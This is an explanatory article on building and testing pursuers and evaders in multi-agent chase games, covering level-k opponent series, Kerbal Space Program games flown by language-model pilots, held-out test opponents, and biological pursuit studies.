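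A related method, the cognitive hierarchy, trains each level against a mixture of all the levels below it. Cui and colleagues combined the two ideas by training one more player as a best response to the whole series, with extra weight on the top two levels. A pursuer trained this way is a useful addition to a pursuit test because it can't rely on the habits of a single evader.

### A ready-made series for pursuit

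POSGGym, the software library that Schwartz and colleagues released with their paper, includes a level-k series for a pursuit game on a grid. The evader has to reach a goal without the pursuer spotting it, so being seen takes the place of being caught. The library's *Pursuit Evasion* page lists the following policies for each role on a 16-by-16 grid:

- levels 0 to 4
- a best response to all five levels
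- eleven policies trained by self-play
- a scripted policy that takes shortest paths

The scripted pursuer goes to the evader's starting point and then to the other places where an evader might start or finish. Its prediction therefore comes from knowing the possible destinations, as in Arney and Peterson's football example.

Level numbers do not mean the same thing everywhere. In the work of Cui and colleagues, level 0 is the random player. In POSGGym, level 0 is already a best response to a random player, so its level 2 corresponds to their level 3. (The player numbers need checking as well. POSGGym's *Getting Started* guide makes agent 0 the evader, while a caption in the paper uses the label "i0" for the version in which the planner controls the pursuer.)

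Because the pursuer and evader have different roles, a higher-level pursuer is not guaranteed to be harder to escape. The level-4 pursuer trains against the level-3 evader, which trains against the level-2 pursuer, and so on down to the level-0 pursuer. The level-3 pursuer belongs to a separate chain that runs through the level-2 evader, the level-1 pursuer and the level-0 evader. Since the level-4 pursuer is not an improved version of the level-3 pursuer, the tester has to measure which is harder to escape.

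Training time can also distort the levels. When Schwartz and colleagues trained a single policy against a mixture of opponents, the evader needed ten times as many training steps as the pursuer before it stopped improving. A tester who gives every policy the same number of steps may end up with a half-trained evader, and then a pursuer that has learned to catch only such evaders.

### The Kerbal games: a scale or a list?

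MIT Lincoln Laboratory built the Kerbal Space Program Differential Games on top of *Kerbal Space Program*, a video game known for its realistic orbital mechanics. In the main group of games, the agent under test flies the pursuing spacecraft. Rodriguez-Fernandez, Carrasco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators*, describe four scripted evaders:

- E1 does not manoeuvre.
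- E2 makes short random manoeuvres when the pursuer is within range.
- E3 flees at full thrust when the pursuer comes within a set distance.
- E4 thrusts constantly in its direction of travel.

Judging by their descriptions, the evaders don't appear to be numbered in order of increasing difficulty. E2 and E3 react to the pursuer, while E4 ignores it and should be easy to predict. The pursuer's starting orbit also varies between scenarios, so differences in results may not be due to the evader.

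Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares (2025), in *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program*, report how close three pilots came to each evader. The naive pilot points the spacecraft at the evader and burns at full thrust. The other two use the language model GPT-3.5, which receives the spacecraft's position and velocity as text and outputs a thrust command. One had a basic prompt, and the other also had a worked example and an instruction to reason step by step.

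| Pilot (average closest approach, metres) | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 268 | 236 | 225 | 216 |
| GPT-3.5, basic prompt | 269 | 295 | 328 | 330 |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 15 | 21 | 22 | 17 |

From E1 to E4, the evaders become steadily harder for the basic GPT-3.5 pilot but steadily easier for the naive pilot. For the reasoning pilot, E4 is easier than E2. The numbering therefore does not represent a measured order of difficulty. The set is still useful because a pilot that can handle all four evaders has shown more than one that can handle only E1, but a pilot that passes E4 would not necessarily pass E3.

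### How the language-model pilots did

Most of the detailed comparisons use E3. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 came within 21.7 metres on average. A small open model, LLaMA-3 8B, averaged 29.4 metres after training on 25 flight logs from a scripted autopilot, better than the autopilot's own average of 36.4. A conventional controller that repeatedly replans its orbit averaged 47.9 metres, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning averaged 2,346. Human players averaged 6.25. The GPT-3.5 pilot came second to a conventional method in the 2024 public competition. Far more capable models have since replaced these language models, so the scores are a poor guide to what a language model could do now.

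The games also test how quickly a pilot decides, because the clock keeps running while it thinks. The LLaMA model trained on 25 logs took about 3.3 seconds to reply. At 18 metres per second, the best approach speed reported for it, the spacecraft travels about 60 metres before the next command arrives. (The reply times given for GPT-3.5 are harder to trust: the five best times in milliseconds are identical to its five best scores in another table.)

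If the clock runs while a pursuer computes its moves, a better predictor that takes longer to compute will also react more slowly. This may be realistic, but a test of prediction alone should give every pursuer the same delay.

In a second group of games, the agent under test is both pursuer and evader. It flies a spacecraft called the bandit, which has to approach a second spacecraft, the lady, while avoiding a third, the guard. *Visual Language Models as Operator Agents in the Space Domain* (Carrasco, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2025) lists four versions. In the first, the lady and the guard are both passive. In the second, the guard pursues the bandit by a simple rule. The third adds a lady that evades, and the fourth has a passive lady and a more advanced guard whose code is hidden. If the tester leaves out the third version and keeps the starting orbits the same, only the guard changes,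 which gives a three-step series of pursuers.

The score, where lower is better, depends on the closest distances to the lady, $d_L$, and to the guard, $d_G$, in metres:

$$d_L^2 + \frac{10^6}{d_G + 0.1}$$

A LLaMA model trained on flight data came within 13 metres of the lady on average, closer than any other pilot, but it also passed within 12 metres of the guard. Its average score was about 105,000, where lower is better. A LLaMA model that also received screenshots came within 18 metres of the lady, stayed 291 metres from the guard and scored about 4,000. A task that measured only distance to the lady would have ranked the first model higher.

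(The same results table includes four conventional controllers, with no distances to the guard. Their figures are identical to the ones that the other 2025 paper gives for E3, so they can't support a comparison in this game.)

### Keeping the test pursuers unfamiliar

The documentation for the Kerbal games, KSPDG, describes them as tools for evaluation, not training. The practical reason is that the game engine can't run the many fast, parallel simulations that reinforcement learning usually needs. The designers also argue that nobody can overfit an agent to a test it can't train on.

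Slow simulation makes overfitting take longer but does not prevent it. The LLaMA models learned from flights recorded in the same game. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues wrote several versions of their prompt, ran them in the games and kept whichever did best. No model weights changed, but the opponents still influenced which prompt the agent used. An opponent is therefore unfamiliar only if it played no part in training the model or choosing the prompt.

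Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests, builds in this separation. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) distinguishes the substrate (the map, objects and physics) from the background population (the other agents). Developers may train their agents in the substrate however they like. The test then places those agents in the same substrate with an unfamiliar background population, and they may not learn during the test. According to *marl-jax* (2023), version 2.0 has 50 environments and more than 256 test scenarios of this kind.

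When a predator-prey game is used to test the prey, the substrate is the arena and the background population is a set of predators the prey has never met. Since the prey already knows the arena, a drop in its performance is probably due to the new predators rather than the map.

Schwartz and colleagues used a simpler version that is easy to copy. They split twelve policies for their pursuit game into two sets of six, trained on one set and tested on the other, then swapped the sets. Every method they compared this way did markedly worse against the unfamiliar set, averaged over all their games.

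### A specification

The design below tests an evader in the particle environment from the first section. Its numbers are a reasonable starting point, not an established standard.

- Fix everything except the pursuer's policy. Use one pursuer with a top speed of 1.3, an evader with a top speed of 1.0, the same acceleration for both and no obstacles. Let both agents push in any direction and see each other's position and velocity. End the chase at contact, when either agent leaves the square, or after 50 steps. At this speed ratio, interception saves about 36% of the time against a crossing target on an open plane, so prediction has room to matter.
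- Vary the prediction in three steps: a chaser, a pursuer that aims halfway to the meeting point, and an interceptor. Give all three the same reaction time, and tune any adjustable settings equally carefully.
- Add learned pursuers as a separate series, because training can improve a pursuer's control as well as its prediction. Start with the chaser as level 0, train a level-1 evader, then a level-2 pursuer, a level-3 evader and a level-4 pursuer. This keeps all the pursuers in one chain. Use reference evaders for this training, not the agent under test.
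- Randomise the starting positions, but give every pursuer the same list of 1,000. Train each learned level from five random seeds, and report the spread.
- Withhold the test pursuers and the list of starts from anyone who trains the agent or chooses its settings. Provide a different set of pursuers for practice, and freeze the agent before the test begins.
- Check the order by running several different evaders against the whole series. If they disagree about which pursuer is hardest, as the three Kerbal pilots did about E1 to E4, report a separate result for each pursuer and don't call the series a scale.

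## What does a trained agent do when it meets an unfamiliar pursuer?

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory ran two early experiments on this question, in 2021 and 2022. Both used a predator-prey game in which three pursuers chased one evader, the agent under test. The evader had learned its policy against pursuers that also had learned policies. The researchers then froze the evader's policy and tested it against scripted pursuers.

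### Three faster interceptors

In *Emergent reinforcement learning behaviors through novel testing conditions*, Zaroukian, Basak and colleagues (2021) trained an evader against three pursuers slower than itself, then tested it against three faster ones, all interceptors. The evader performed impressively overall, but its results varied widely from chase to chase, and the random starting positions and velocities explained little of the variation.

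Watching the chases was more informative. When the evader escaped, it soon began to circle the arena. In the other chases, it often ended up in a corner, doubled back and ran into a pursuer.

To put numbers on this, the researchers tracked the evader's angle as seen from the centre of the arena, and computed its entropy over a moving window of time. Entropy measures how evenly something is spread over the available possibilities. Suppose a tester divides the full circle into eight equal sectors, and $p_i$ is the share of the window that the evader spends in sector $i$. The entropy in bits is

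$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An evader that circles steadily through all eight sectors scores 3 bits, one that shuttles evenly between two sectors in a corner scores 1 bit, and one that stays in a single sector scores 0. A sudden drop in the score therefore shows when the evader stops circling. The window has to cover about a full lap, or an evader that is circling smoothly will look stuck.

Zaroukian and colleagues suggest, based on the timing of these changes, that coming close to the centre of the arena triggers the circling. This is in slight tension with their finding that starting positions explained little of how well evaders did, since an evader that starts near the centre should then do better. A tester could check this directly by starting the evader at the centre in half the chases and near a wall in the rest.

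The bigger problem is that the pursuers' speed and strategy changed together. Separating their effects would require also testing slower interceptors and faster learned pursuers.

### One evader, five teams

The second experiment changed only the pursuers' policies. In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (2022), Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues trained three pursuers and an evader together for 100,000 episodes of 25 steps in an obstacle-free version of the particle environment. They then tested the evader, which had a slight physical advantage, against five teams of pursuers. Each team played 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, giving it a million steps in which to touch the evader.

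| Team of three pursuers | Total collisions | Average steps per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 chasers | 144 | 6,944 |
| 2 chasers, 1 interceptor | 907 | 1,103 |
| 1 chaser, 2 interceptors | 1,109 | 902 |
| 3 interceptors | 1,377 | 726 |
| 3 learned pursuers (its training partners) | 99,700 | 10 |

The particle environment normally counts every step of contact as a collision, so some of the 99,700 collisions may come from pursuers that stayed in contact with the evader.

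The evader also ranged more widely against the learned team than against the scripted teams. For each episode, Sharma and colleagues computed the evader's average distance from its own mean position, in an arena that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. This distance was between 0.50 and 0.55 against all four scripted teams, but between 0.75 and 0.85 against the learned team, with more spread.

The position maps, which record how long the evader spent in each part of the arena, are better evidence of circling than the average radius. An evader that wandered evenly over the whole square would have an average radius of about 0.77, which is within the range for the learned team. Against the scripted teams, the maps show two distinct circling patterns.

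Simple geometry explains why circling works so well against chasers. Suppose the evader runs round a circle of radius $R$ at speed $v$, and a chaser follows at a lower speed $s$. Ignoring inertia, the chaser settles onto a smaller circle with the same centre and completes its laps in the same time, so the smaller circle has radius $Rs/v$. The chaser's path always points at the evader, so the line between them is a tangent to the smaller circle, and by Pythagoras its length is

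$$R\sqrt{1 - s^2/v^2}$$

In the particle environment, the default speeds are 1.3 for the evader and 1.0 for the chaser. When the evader runs in a circle of radius 0.525, the gap between them is 0.34. This is larger than the capture radius of 0.125, so the chaser never catches the evader. Adding two more chasers hardly helps. All three follow the same formula and ignore one another, so they drift towards the same spot on the smaller circle, behind the evader.

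### What position maps can tell a tester

Sharma and colleagues wanted to recognise an agent's strategy from its movements, partly to help catch enemy targets. They divided the arena into a 5-by-5 grid and counted the evader's steps in each cell. Using those 25 counts, ten standard classification programs each identified, with at least 96% accuracy, which team the evader had faced.

Finer grids separated the teams less well, which the researchers found counter-intuitive. This is probably because 1,000 steps can cover at most a tenth of the 10,000 cells in their finest grid, so two similar chases may share few cells.

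A map can show a tester a change in behaviour even when the scores are close, as they were for the teams with two and three interceptors. But it doesn't record the order of events. An evader that circles for half the chase and then gets stuck could produce much the same map as one that alternates between circling and getting stuck, though the moving entropy would distinguish them. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) argues more broadly that reward curves are not enough, and uses methods from neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour to analyse agents that forage under threat from predators.

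### Did the policy contain hidden behaviour?

Sharma and colleagues infer that a learned policy may contain effective behaviour that appears only when opponents differ from those in training, a point Sharma repeated in a U.S. Army (2022) press release. Their experiment supports a weaker version of this claim. The full claim appeals to test designers because it implies that tests against familiar opponents can miss some of what an agent is able to do.

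The comparison uses only the fully trained versions of the evader's training partners. The evader may have learned to circle earlier, while those pursuers were still unskilled, and kept doing it. A record of the evader's positions throughout training would show whether this happened.

The short training episodes matter too. At the default speed, an evader starting from rest covers about 3.0 units in 25 steps, and one lap of a circle of radius 0.525 is 3.3 units. It could not quite have finished a lap in training, whoever was chasing it, whereas 1,000 steps leave time for about 39. Sustained circling was therefore bound to be new. (Length can't explain the difference *between* teams, since the learned pursuers also played 1,000-step episodes in the test.)

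The policy also does not need a stock of hidden strategies to produce these results. An evader that only keeps away from nearby pursuers and from the edge might trace a tidy circle when three uncoordinated pursuers trail behind it, and a ragged path when a coordinated team keeps cutting it off. Both circling patterns appeared against every scripted team, which counts against Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that the evader adjusts its radius to suit its pursuers. Which pattern appears may depend on where the chase begins or whether the evader circles clockwise.

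Finally, these results all come from one trained evader. The paper cites earlier work in which teams trained separately under identical conditions came to behave differently. Five thousand episodes are enough to measure this evader's policy precisely, but they provide very little evidence about how an evader from another training run would behave.

*Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) gives a cleaner example, though it illustrates only one chase. Its learned evader, which moves between the nodes of a network, meets pursuers that take the shortest path to their target. It never trained against such pursuers, but it escapes by leading them repeatedly around a loop. An evader computed by dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end of the game, also escapes them, so the looping seems to be sound play rather than an accident.

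### Stopping at the interceptor

A tester who had only the scripted pursuers would probably conclude that this evader is very hard to catch. The series would seem demanding, because going from chasers to interceptors raised the number of collisions almost tenfold. Yet even the hardest team touched the evader only once in 726 steps, or about once in 29 games of the usual 25 steps.

The learned team touched the agent 72 times as often, about two and a half times per 25-step game. The scripted results don't predict this. If anything, they suggest that collisions would level off, since replacing the first chaser with an interceptor added 763 collisions and replacing the other two added 202 and 268.

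More chases would not have helped. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, hypothesizes that a deterministic opponent keeps leading play into the same narrow set of situations. If that holds for chases, an agent trained in a thousand of them against a pursuer that follows one formula may encounter far fewer different situations than the number suggests.

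The learned pursuers had at least two advantages, since they had trained as a team and had trained against the same evader used in the test. The gap therefore may not reflect the value of learning alone. To separate the two advantages, a tester could add a scripted team that surrounds the evader, like Grupen's pincer, and a learned team that trained against a different evader.

The same gap appears in current work with much more realistic vehicles. Gavin and Bronz ran 10,000 simulated chases for each pairing of three net-carrying pursuers with one evader. Their scripted chasers also steer away from walls and one another. The table gives the catch rate for two of their evaders, one trained only against those scripted chasers and one against a growing collection of learned pursuers.

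| Three pursuers | Evader trained on scripted chasers | Evader trained on learned pursuers |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted chasers | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Fast Response Proportional Navigation | 46.8% | 2.9% |
| The same rule, plus avoidance of walls and teammates | 47.0% | 20.0% |
| Their best learned pursuers | 91.3% | 88.4% |

A tester who used only the scripted chasers would rate both evaders as nearly uncatchable. The guidance rule's result in the second column is also easy to misread, because the rule ignores walls and teammates. In 69.7% of its chases against the stronger evader, a pursuer crashed while the evader flew on. Adding simple avoidance raised the catch rate from 2.9% to 20.0% without improving the pursuers' predictions.

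### Getting behind the pursuer

*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes an evader that beats a scripted pursuer with a trick that is easy to understand. One quadrotor chases another in a 6 by 6 by 3 metre arena. The pursuer tries to close in while keeping the evader inside a cone-shaped field of view (FOV) in front of it. The main score is the in-FOV rate, the share of time the evader spends inside that cone, so a low rate is good for the evader.

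The researchers trained evaders in three ways. In plain self-play, each side faces only the latest version of its opponent. In fictitious self-play, each side faces a random mixture of earlier versions. Prioritised fictitious self-play picks the more challenging versions more often. The table gives the in-FOV rate when the scripted pursuer chases successive versions of each evader. For comparison, the same pursuer keeps a scripted evader in view 16% of the time.

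| Evader's training | First version | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 16% | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| Fictitious self-play | 12% | 3% | 12% | 5% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 8% | 7% | 58% | 30% |

(The labels in the original tables are ambiguous. In the text, Tang and colleagues credit the fictitious self-play evader with a rate that rises to 0.81, but by their own definition that would mean it was getting worse. The numbers make sense if the rising row belongs to learned pursuers chasing the scripted evader, and the table above follows that reading.)

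The trick comes from an evader trained by self-play. The scripted pursuer always turns directly towards its target, but it turns slowly. The evader dashes past to get behind it, then slows down briefly until the pursuer begins to turn. After that, the evader circles, staying outside the cone as the pursuer rotates. The pause is probably useful because the evader has to circle in the same direction as the pursuer turns to stay behind it, and waiting lets it see which direction that is.

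A circling evader is harder to keep in view when it is close, because the pursuer has to rotate at $v/r$, where $v$ is the evader's speed and $r$ its distance. At 3 metres per second, an evader 3 metres away requires a turn of 57 degrees per second, and one 1 metre away requires 172. Because the score counts only what the pursuer can see, the safest place in the arena is just behind the pursuer, though hovering there would be reckless in a game that ended when the pursuer came within a capture radius.

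Tang and colleagues also flew the policies on real quadrotors without further training. In one flight, the evader dashed to the side of the arena, reversed and slipped behind the pursuer. In another, it darted left and right until the pursuer lost sight of it. The paper gives no success rates for these flights, so they show that the manoeuvres are physically possible, but not how reliable they are.

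As training went on, the prioritised evader became easier for the simple scripted pursuer to track, with the in-FOV rate rising from 7% to 58% before falling back to 30%. Tang and colleagues call this a slight vulnerability to simple opponents, which seems to understate the problem. An unfamiliar pursuer may be a simple one, and a tester who drops the easy pursuers once an agent has coped with hard ones would miss this failure.

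The fighting-game agent in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained against old copies of itself until it played like a human expert. One player then found that they could beat it just by crouching at the edge of the stage. The agent did not attack and eventually fell off the other side.

How much an unfamiliar strategy hurts an agent depends on the game. *PillagerBench* (2025) had an agent built on a language model play repeated Minecraft contests against a copy of itself, then tested it against built-in opponents. Its average margin improved from −8 to −1.8 points after 15 episodes in a contest where the opponent's strategy made little difference, but fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 episodes in one where the opponent's strategy mattered much more. A chase is surely more like the second contest, since an evader mostly has to deal with the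 pursuer's strategy.

### When is exploiting a weakness a skill?

A good evader should find and exploit an opponent's weakness. In a test, this success counts as skill if the pursuers the agent will meet in use are likely to share the weakness. If the weakness exists only because of how the tester wrote the pursuer, the result mostly reflects the tester's code.

A pursuer's slow turning could be a realistic limit or an artificial weakness. *The allometry of vertebrate pursuit predation* (Koopmans, 2026) describes a biological model called the turning gambit, in which a faster predator closes in from behind and, at a certain distance, the smaller prey makes a sharp turn that the predator can't match. *Bigger, faster, but still outfoxed* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) reports that, in a comparison of animals on land, in the air and in water, prey could often turn more sharply than their predators,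 but generally not by enough to make up for being slower. A tester who makes a pursuer turn slowly should therefore have a reason, such as measurements of a real vehicle.

Replacing a pursuer's policy while keeping its body can show where a weakness lies, and the AgilePE results allow roughly this comparison. The scripted pursuer kept the prioritised evaders in view between 7% and 58% of the time, depending on the version. The last learned pursuer from the same training kept each of them in view more than 82% of the time. So the airframe could turn fast enough, and the evaders succeeded against the scripted pursuer largely because of its script.

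Another check is to change the pursuer slightly, for example by making its reaction time 10% shorter or its turns a little faster. An evasion that depends on exact timing will then fail. *RevengeBench* (2026) gives coding agents an opponent's source code and asks them to write a program that beats it. The request is worded to discourage exploits that would defeat that exact code but fail after a minor change.

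A weakness may also disappear once the evader has used it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) analyses games in which the opponent repairs its errors during play, so that past wins overstate the chance of winning again. Its real example is Libratus, a poker program that computed new responses between sessions to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. A scripted pursuer makes no such repairs, so a dash behind its back works on the thousandth chase just as it did on the first. The evader's escape rate against it is therefore too optimistic a forecast unless the real attacker also never learns.

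Sometimes an evader escapes by exploiting a flaw in the test rather than a weakness in the pursuer. In Gavin and Bronz's arena, evaders learned to stay close to the walls, where the pursuers tended not to follow. The researchers then penalised the evader for entering a buffer zone along each wall. This produced more interesting flying, but a real intruder would not have to keep away from walls, and if real pursuers also avoid them, staying close to a wall is a good tactic.

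The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular benchmark in which learned teams fight scripted ones, had a worse fault. Its creators described the opponent as the game's built-in AI at the "very difficult" level. *SMAClite* (2023) tested three of its scenarios by running agents that acted at random against different difficulty levels with the same random seed. The enemy behaved identically every time, and the rewards matched to at least the tenth decimal place. After then removing the AI opponent altogether, the researchers concluded that it had never given the enemy units any orders. The units were following a single instruction in the map file to advance on a fixed point and attack.

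According to *MARPO* (2025), the benchmark's narrow range of opponents often led to overfitting, and a successor called SMAC-HARD addresses this by mixing opponent scripts and switching between them at random. *SLICR* (2026) extends SMAC-HARD with learned opponents and an explicit split between training and test opponents. The original check is still worth copying for any series of pursuers before comparing how well agents escape them. It runs each pursuer from the same starts and with the same seed against an evader that moves at random, to confirm that the pursuers' paths differ.

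## Is a pursuer that predicts better always harder to escape?

Imagine a room with two exits. The evader runs for one and, at the same moment, the pursuer picks one to guard. If they choose the same exit, the pursuer catches the evader. Otherwise the evader gets away.

Suppose the evader goes left 80% of the time. A pursuer that guards an exit at random catches it half the time. A pursuer that has learned the evader's habit, and always guards the left exit, catches it 80% of the time. (Guarding left 80% of the time, to mirror the habit, is a tempting mistake. It works in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of chases.)

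Now suppose the evader tosses a fair coin to choose between left and right. Every pursuer then catches it 50% of the time, however much data it has on the evader's past choices. In general, if the evader goes left with probability $p$, the best possible predictor catches it with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is lowest when $p$ is one half.

Relying on the evader's habit is also risky for the pursuer. If the evader switches to always going right, the pursuer that always guards left never catches it, while the one that guards at random still catches it half the time. The better predictor is therefore harder to escape if the evader has the expected habit, no harder if it chooses at random, and much easier if it has switched to always going right.

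Even odds are best only when the exits are equally good. Suppose the right exit is so wide that a pursuer guarding it stops the evader only half the time. If the evader goes left with probability $p$, the catch rate is $p$ when the pursuer guards left and $(1-p)/2$ when it guards right. These rates are equal when $p = 1/3$, so the evader should use the wide exit two-thirds of the time. No pursuer can then catch it in more than a third of chases.

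### Unpredictable evasion

Biologists call this kind of useful unpredictability protean behaviour. Miller and Cliff (1994), in *Co-Evolution of Pursuit and Evasion I*, argue that it evolves because predators that can predict their prey's movements catch predictable prey more easily. A rabbit that always took the shortest escape route, for example, would be easier for a fox to catch. They cite an experiment in which moths that tumbled erratically had a 40% higher escape rate per encounter with a bat than moths that didn't tumble. The two groups were different types of moth, so other differences between them may have contributed.

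In game theory, choosing at random between several courses of action is called a mixed strategy. Miller and Cliff explain that players don't need one in a game of perfect information, where each side always knows what the other has done. This result doesn't fully apply to a real chase, even when both sides see each other perfectly, because the theory assumes that decisions take no time. A real pursuer has a reaction delay, during which it is committed to its earlier decision and can't respond to the evader's latest move.

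Real prey may behave like the evader with unequal exits. *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* suggests that prey use several escape directions that gain them time on the predator, and that using more than one keeps them hard to predict.

Some predators strike where they expect their prey to go. When a tentacled snake feints with its body, a nearby fish makes a fast reflex turn called a C-start. *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* describes newborn snakes, which had never hunted, striking where this reflex would take the fish's head. When a sheet of glass stopped the fish from feeling the snake's movement, the fish did not turn, but the snakes still struck at the expected place. Their prediction works only on fish that have the reflex, and only when something triggers it.

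Fleeing unpredictably protects prey less when the predator can correct itself during the chase. *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics* (Szopa-Comley and Ioannou, 2022) tested predatory fish called blue acaras against artificial prey moved by a robot under the tank. The prey fled when a fish came within 27 centimetres, at the same angle in all 20 trials for some fish and at a random angle each time for the others.

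The random escapes did not clearly increase the time the fish took to catch the prey. Fish that faced predictable prey approached faster if the prey was going to flee directly away, which suggests they had learned its habit. Fish that faced random prey approached at a medium speed. When the prey fled at a sharp angle towards them, these fish accelerated harder than the others did.

These fish could change course after seeing which way the prey fled. This was fairly easy in the test because the prey moved at only 15.8 centimetres per second and kept to a straight line after its first choice of direction. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou note that unpredictable escapes may work better against ambush predators, which typically don't correct their course once they strike.

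### When less anticipation helps

Hawks give a more direct answer to the question, because their steering rule relies less on anticipation than a falcon's does and suits erratic prey better. Falcons intercept prey in the open using proportional navigation. Brighton and Taylor (2019), in *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit*, studied five Harris' hawks chasing an artificial target that manoeuvred erratically. They found that the hawks combine weak proportional navigation with a weak tendency to turn directly towards the target. In the form given in *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points*, the hawk's turn rate is

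$$\dot\gamma(t) = N\,\dot\lambda(t-\tau) - K\,\delta(t-\tau)$$

where $\dot\lambda$ is the rotation rate of the line of sight, $\delta$ is the angle between the hawk's heading and the target, $\tau$ is the reaction delay, and $N$ and $K$ set the strength of the two responses.

The second term helps because a target can reverse direction much faster than it can change its position. A sudden turn immediately changes how the line of sight rotates, and the rotation may have changed again by the time the hawk responds. The angle to the target changes more slowly, so it is still roughly right after a short delay. The same rule leads hawks to chase from behind, which may also help them avoid collisions among trees.

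A pursuer can also work without assuming anything about the evader's strategy, but it may take longer to catch the evader. *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies* (2026) presents such a steering rule for a pursuer that cannot turn sharply. In simulation, a pursuer using the rule caught an evader that a human steered erratically. It took 1.61 seconds to catch an evader playing the optimal strategy, compared with 0.78 seconds for a pursuer that also played optimally.

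### Three evaders, three rankings

The March 2026 study by Gavin and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on the evader. It includes 10,000 simulated chases for each pairing of three pursuers and three evaders. One evader hovers in place. The second follows a potential field, a formula that steers it away from the pursuer and the walls. The third learned its policy while training against the learned pursuer. The table gives catch rates in the 40-metre arena.

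| Pursuer | Hovering evader | Potential-field evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Fast Response Proportional Navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Learned pursuer | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

The pursuers rank differently against each evader. The chaser is hardest for the hovering evader to escape, the guidance rule for the potential-field evader, and the learned pursuer for the learned evader. With 10,000 chases per pairing, random variation between chases is about half a percentage point, far too little to explain these differences. But the results for the learned agents in each arena come from only one trained pursuer and one trained evader.

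The strangest result is the learned pursuer's failure against a target that doesn't move. It rarely crashed in these chases, but it ran out of time in 74.0% of them. Gavin and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the pursuer probably never met a hovering target in training, because its opponent was always trying to escape. The other is that it has no memory, so it can detect that the target is still now but not that it has been still for several seconds, and it keeps acting as if the target will flee. The first explanation seems stronger, since the chaser has no memory either and caught the hovering target every time.

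The ranking of pursuers also depends on whether they are scored by capture rate or capture time. The chaser caught the hovering evader slightly more often than the guidance rule did, but it took 6.65 seconds on average, compared with 2.70 for the guidance rule.

In the small arena, 8 metres across, the learned evader escapes the guidance rule more often than it escapes the chaser, but nearly all of its escapes are again pursuer crashes. The chaser catches it in 58.3% of chases, and the guidance rule catches it in 37.7%. Against the chaser, its evade rate is 40.0%, of which crashes account for 39.3 percentage points and survival to the time limit for 0.8. Against the guidance rule, its evade rate is 59.9%, and crashes account for all but 0.1 points.

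Among chases that ended in capture or at the time limit, the chaser caught the evader in 98.6% and the guidance rule caught it in 99.7%. Those figures overstate how well both pursuers do, because excluding crashes probably removes the hardest chases. Still, the gap between 58.3% and 37.7% reflects how often each pursuer left the arena or hit the ground, so it is poor evidence about prediction.

The learned pursuer trained for the small arena also caught the hovering evader in 90.7% of chases, compared with 20.7% in the large arena. Gavin and colleagues suggest that the small arena's walls restricted the evader during training, so the pursuer more often met a nearly stationary target. The same training method therefore produced a pursuer with a serious weakness against hovering in the large arena, but only a slight one in the small arena.

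### Recognising the evader

If each pursuer suits a different evader, a natural solution is to identify the evader and choose the pursuer to match. Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025) tried this in a test of the pursuers, described in *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*. Two drones hunt a third through a simulated city. One flies high and has a wide view, while the other flies low, can see under trees, and makes the interception. The pursuers don't know where the evader started or where it is going.

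The researchers used the level-k method to build two evaders and two pursuing teams, called A and B here. Team A trained to catch evader A, which follows a fixed strategy. Evader B trained to escape team A, and team B trained to catch evader B. The researchers then added a classifier, a program that estimates during the chase which evader the team is facing and switches the team to the matching policy.

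| Starting team | Evader | Wins without switching | Wins with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80% | 80% |
| A | B | 3% | 28% |
| B | B | 60% | 45% |
| B | A | 10% | 18% |

Team B is further along in the series, yet it caught evader A far less often than team A did. Team A spotted the unfamiliar evader B at some point in 68% of chases, but kept it in view only 7.6% of the time, compared with 45% for evader A. Difficulty finding an unfamiliar evader therefore does not fully explain the teams' failures.

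The classifier raised the average of the four win rates from about 38% to 43%. It helped when the starting team was wrong for the evader, but it lowered the win rate by 15 percentage points when team B started and was right for the evader. If the two evaders are equally likely, allowing switches raises the win rate from 41.5% to 54% when team A starts and lowers it from 35% to 31.5% when team B starts. The classifier is therefore worth having only when team A starts.

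The classifier identified the evader correctly 98% of the time in training, but was much slower to do so in actual chases. Kalanther and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which the pursuers never changed policy partway through a chase. As soon as the classifier switched policies, the chase became unlike any it had been trained on.

Matching the pursuers to the most likely evader can be the wrong choice even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, as the group explains in a follow-up, *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026). Suppose, using the win rates above, that there is a 47% chance of facing evader A and a 53% chance of facing evader B. Team B, which matches the more likely evader, would win 0.47 × 10% + 0.53 × 60% = 36.5% of chases. Team A would win 0.47 × 80%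 + 0.53 × 3% = 39.2%. Team A is the better choice, even though evader A is less likely, because a correct match gives it a 70-point advantage over team B, while team B's advantage when correctly matched is 57 points.

Switching can also cause problems for the pursuing policies. A policy that takes over in the middle of a chase may start from a position it never reached in training, and then play badly even against the evader it trained to catch.

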